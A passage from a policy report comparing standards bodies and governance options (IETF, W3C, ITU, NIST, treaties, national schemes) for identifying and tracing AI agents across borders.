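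Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote the DNSid draft, raised a problem that matters more for accountability. The proposal left identity to the WIMSE and OAuth groups, but their credentials identify running software and eventually expire. Somebody investigating an agent months later needs to know who was responsible for it at the time. Ihsanullah asked whether the new group would identify this as a gap or assume another group was handling it, and the minutes record no answer.

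The organisers took the dispute over scope to a new mailing list. In October the charter of another IETF group listed agentproto among the groups it would coordinate with. This suggests the effort was continuing but does not show that the IETF had approved it.

### Discovery and auditing

A proposal on discovery, meaning how one agent finds another, made faster progress but also had a difficult meeting in Vienna. According to the IETF's minutes (2026), Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable, and Éric Vyncke, the director responsible for the proposal, was unsure afterwards whether it would lead to a group.

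Supporters then narrowed the plan, and its name changed from "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities" to "Discovery of Agents With Names", which kept the abbreviation DAWN. On 31 August another director, Roman Danyliw, blocked the charter. According to the IETF ballot, he asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the internet, and whether a promise to "consider" security let the group ignore it.

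The charter in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) addresses both questions by limiting discovery to a local network, a single organisation, or cooperating parties that already trust one another, and by requiring protection against tampering. One person's objection delayed the work but made it clearer. By 22 October, three months after the Vienna meeting, the steering group had approved the charter and DAWN was an active working group.

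DAWN's charter excludes searches of the whole internet, managing agents' identities and methods for judging whether to trust them. A standard from the group could help the Canadian operator's agent find the right agent at a Singaporean company it already works with, but it would not help the hotel work out who had sent an order.

Auditing had a slower start. Kühlewind (2026) requested a meeting on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined on 6 July. The IETF then put the subject on its agenda for San Francisco in November, where it set aside 30 of the session's 90 minutes for debate on the scope and charter and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. Even if the IETF approves a group, hotels will probably have to wait years for a finished standard that links different companies' records.

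Existing groups can take on work on agents without this process. According to a comment on the DAWN ballot, WIMSE was adopting Kasselman and colleagues' draft on agent authentication in late August. Narrow proposals also meet less opposition. When the IETF (2025) polled a meeting on Web Bot Auth, which lets software sign its web requests, 120 people thought the IETF was the right place for the work and one disagreed, compared with a split of 158 to 30 for agentproto.

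### W3C, ISO/IEC and the Linux Foundation

Most of W3C's discussion of agent identity takes place in community groups, which anyone can join but whose reports are not W3C standards. Chang (2025) reports that one group discussed how organisations could use OpenID Federation, a way of establishing trust between identity systems, for communication between agents. Another, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, plans to cover identity, delegation and logs, according to its draft charter.

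The group that works on credentials banned bots from its mailing list in April 2026, at the same meeting where it saw a demonstration of the framework now called KYA-OS, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

ISO/IEC's most relevant contribution may be an old one, the tree of object identifiers it shares with the ITU, in which each authority can divide its branch among others. At the June meeting the ITU recorded a new registration authority for Burkina Faso, whose branch is 2.16.854. The 2 stands for the part that ISO and the ITU run together, 16 for countries and 854 for Burkina Faso. The national authority could assign an operator 2.16.854.7, and the operator could give its agents 2.16.854.7.1, 2.16.854.7.2 and so on. Agents would then have a national prefix, with no fixed limit on how many could be numbered, but anyone could copy an agent's identifier, as with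 a radio call sign.

The Linux Foundation's projects have the advantage that companies already use them. Its Agentic AI Foundation is also working on a common set of terms for agents, as are DAWN, FG-TIDA and the supporters of agentproto. If each defines "agent" differently, a rule that applies to "every agent" could cover different software depending on whose definition a lawmaker copied.

### NIST's initiative and the Singapore Consensus

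NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and fund or carry out research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments by 2 April on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation.

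The initiative relies on companies to write the standards, but its aims are national as well as technical. The announcement refers to "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology. That wording could make other governments wary of a standard NIST promotes, even if the standard is good. The ambition also contrasts with the single American contribution to Study Group 17 in June, although American companies are much more active in the IETF and the Linux Foundation.

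The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety research, includes the principle that agents should have traceable identities. Two governments could accept that principle and still disagree about whether to trace an instance or an operator, who should hold the name, and when a court may see it. A research agenda cannot settle those questions, but it can make it harder for either government to dismiss traceability as the other's idea.

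### The case for a treaty body

Only states can order an operator in their territory to register, hand over records or stop an agent. A treaty could commit each state to give such orders when another state asks. It would also give poorer countries a formal say, which they lack in an industry project, and would remain in force if any one company went bankrupt or lost interest.

The main objection to a treaty is that states may not agree, or may agree on rules that other people have good reason to fear. When the ITU's members met in Dubai in 2012 to revise a treaty on international telecommunications, 89 states signed the new text at the conference and 55 did not. The United States and many European countries refused, partly because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet. A treaty on agents' identities could cause the same argument, because it would create a record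 of what people ask their agents to do.

A treaty also does little when the responsible state won't act, as Starlink's dispute with Iran shows. A treaty would help the hotel most where states already want to cooperate but have no quick way to do it.

### The case for an open technical body

The IETF's January article argues that an open process brings together many points of view, so the result suits more companies and spreads further than one vendor's design. DAWN's charter offers some support for this, because critics exposed an impossible goal and the group dropped it before anyone had spent years on it. An engineer from the Brazilian firm could also join an IETF mailing list for free, without the government's permission.

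Formally opening a standards body to everyone does not give everyone equal influence. Following several working groups takes a lot of time, and large companies can pay people to do it, while the hotel in Japan is unlikely to send anybody.

An engineering body is also poorly placed to answer legal questions. At the agentproto meeting, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would show who owned an agent, so that somebody could be held legally liable for it, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. The IETF could define a field for the owner's name, but it has no authority to make the company named there liable for what the agent does.

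### The case for industry projects

Speed is the best reason to leave standards to industry. A2A reached a stable version 11 months after its launch, while the IETF took about three months after the Vienna meeting just to approve DAWN's charter. Projects like A2A also test a design in real products, which reveals faults that a committee might miss.

Fast changes make more work for everyone else. Participants at the agentproto meeting noted that MCP was about to remove its built-in sessions, so a system that relied on them to connect an agent's requests would need another way to do so. Companies also have to follow several protocols at once, the subject of *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026).

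The larger weakness is that companies that build agents may neglect the people who bear the consequences. For example, A2A's one-sided Agent Cards help customers more than the hotel. Payment companies have better incentives because they lose money to fraud, but their rules cover only purchases.

### The case for national standards and mutual recognition

A government can set standards without waiting for other countries. China published its standards about six months after the first pilots of its protocols, and the first identity codes followed within weeks. National standards can also fit local law. For example, Japan could require a company number from businesses, and another country could let private users remain anonymous unless a court intervened.

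The difficulty comes when the agents cross a border. If n countries each have their own system and recognise one another in pairs, they need

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

agreements. Five countries would need 10, and 20 would need 190. All 194 members of the ITU would need 18,721. A shared directory, like the one for passports, would reduce the technical work to one connection per country. Each country would still have to decide which of the others to trust, and He and colleagues predict that those decisions will follow differences in the rule of law.

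Countries that recognise one another's identifiers also need similar minimum checks. Suppose Japan accepts every identifier that Singapore accepts, and Singapore accepts those of a third country that checks nothing. An operator rejected in Japan could register in the third country and gain acceptance in Japan through Singapore. To prevent this, an agreement could cover only identifiers that the other country issued itself, or require the credential to show who carried out the original check.

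### Separate Chinese and Western systems

China has its own agent protocols and identity codes, while American companies started MCP and A2A. This does not necessarily mean that the world will end up with two incompatible systems.

The IETF meetings do not fit that picture well. Of the eight people who presented the case for agentproto, five worked for Huawei, China Mobile or Alibaba, two for Cisco and one for Nokia, according to the affiliations in the draft minutes. Huawei's Canadian branch and China Mobile also gave the opening presentations on discovery, according to the agenda in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026). A participant from Alibaba said the company was deploying MCP. Chinese companies would be unlikely to put this much effort into designing shared protocols if they wanted nothing to do with them.

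Still, a company can prepare for both outcomes. Huawei joined the pilots of China's own protocols and the IETF's work, and any company that sells equipment worldwide has a reason to support whatever its customers use. A company that presents a proposal also may not adopt the finished standard. Chinese firms' role at the IETF is therefore good evidence against a simple split between protocols, but weaker evidence that China will accept foreign identifiers at home.

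A split over trust is more likely. Websites' security certificates follow the same technical standard everywhere, but browser makers choose which issuers to accept. In 2015 an Egyptian company misused authority that the China Internet Network Information Center had given it and created false certificates for Google's websites. Google and Mozilla then stopped accepting new certificates from the centre, even though the formats were compatible. The hotel's software could likewise read a Chinese agent's credential and refuse it because the issuer was not on its list.

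If the lists stayed separate, operators could register on both, which would be a small expense for a large company and a bigger one for a person with a single agent. A gateway that translated one system's credentials into the other's would spare them the second registration, but it might lose details such as the 4-room limit, and the hotel would have to trust whoever ran the gateway. Common formats would make the translation unnecessary, even if governments never agreed on a common list.

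### Matching tasks to venues

Certificates also offer a useful precedent for dividing the work. The ITU and ISO/IEC published the basic format, called X.509. The IETF later wrote detailed rules for using it on the internet, and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which issuers their products trust. Each group could change its part without starting again.

| Task | Most suitable venue | Position in late 2026 |
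|---|---|---|
| Define agents, instances and operators | IETF, with the other bodies reusing its terms | At least four efforts to define terms |
| Set the identifier format | IETF, perhaps with national branches from ISO/IEC and the ITU | Competing drafts |
| Prove identity and limits on authority | IETF for the credentials, Linux Foundation projects for their use in MCP and A2A | Drafts, with no complete system in wide use |
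| Join records across companies | IETF | A proposed group on auditing |
| Verify companies | National company registers and the Legal Entity Identifier system | Working for companies, but seldom linked to agents |
| List the issuers that each state authorises | ITU, or a directory like the one for passports | No body has taken this on |
| Obtain a hidden name from abroad | Agreements between states | No procedure designed for agents |
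| Stop a dangerous agent abroad | Agreements between states, with contacts at large operators | No procedure designed for agents |
| Hear appeals against suspension | An independent panel, with courts as a last resort | No international panel |
| Make identification compulsory | National law for risky activities, payment networks for purchases | Mostly voluntary |

The unclaimed tasks all require somebody to make a decision about a particular person or company. Engineers can specify how a registry announces that it has suspended the Singaporean operator, but somebody else has to decide whether the operator deserved to be suspended. FG-TIDA could study the conditions for such decisions, but it excludes AI governance, which may keep it from proposing who should make them.

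There is also a gap in verifying private individuals. The Legal Entity Identifier does not cover them, the ITU leaves their digital identity to each state, and DAWN excludes the subject. A person in a country without a suitable digital ID might therefore be unable to get an accepted identifier for an agent. A scheme could let banks or other organisations vouch for such people, as long as the hotel knew what those organisations had checked.

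Emergency contacts would be the easiest of the missing pieces to provide. Countries in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already keep 24-hour contact points for urgent requests about computer crime. A similar network for agents could begin with a few willing governments and the largest operators, before anyone agreed on a worldwide identifier. Each contact would need a way to check that a request to stop an agent was genuine, since someone could use a false one to shut down a competitor's business. If an agent was still moving through a company's systems at 3 a.m., the network could get a warning to someone able to stop it that night. An ordinary complaint would be enough for less urgent problems, such as the hotel's 36 empty rooms.
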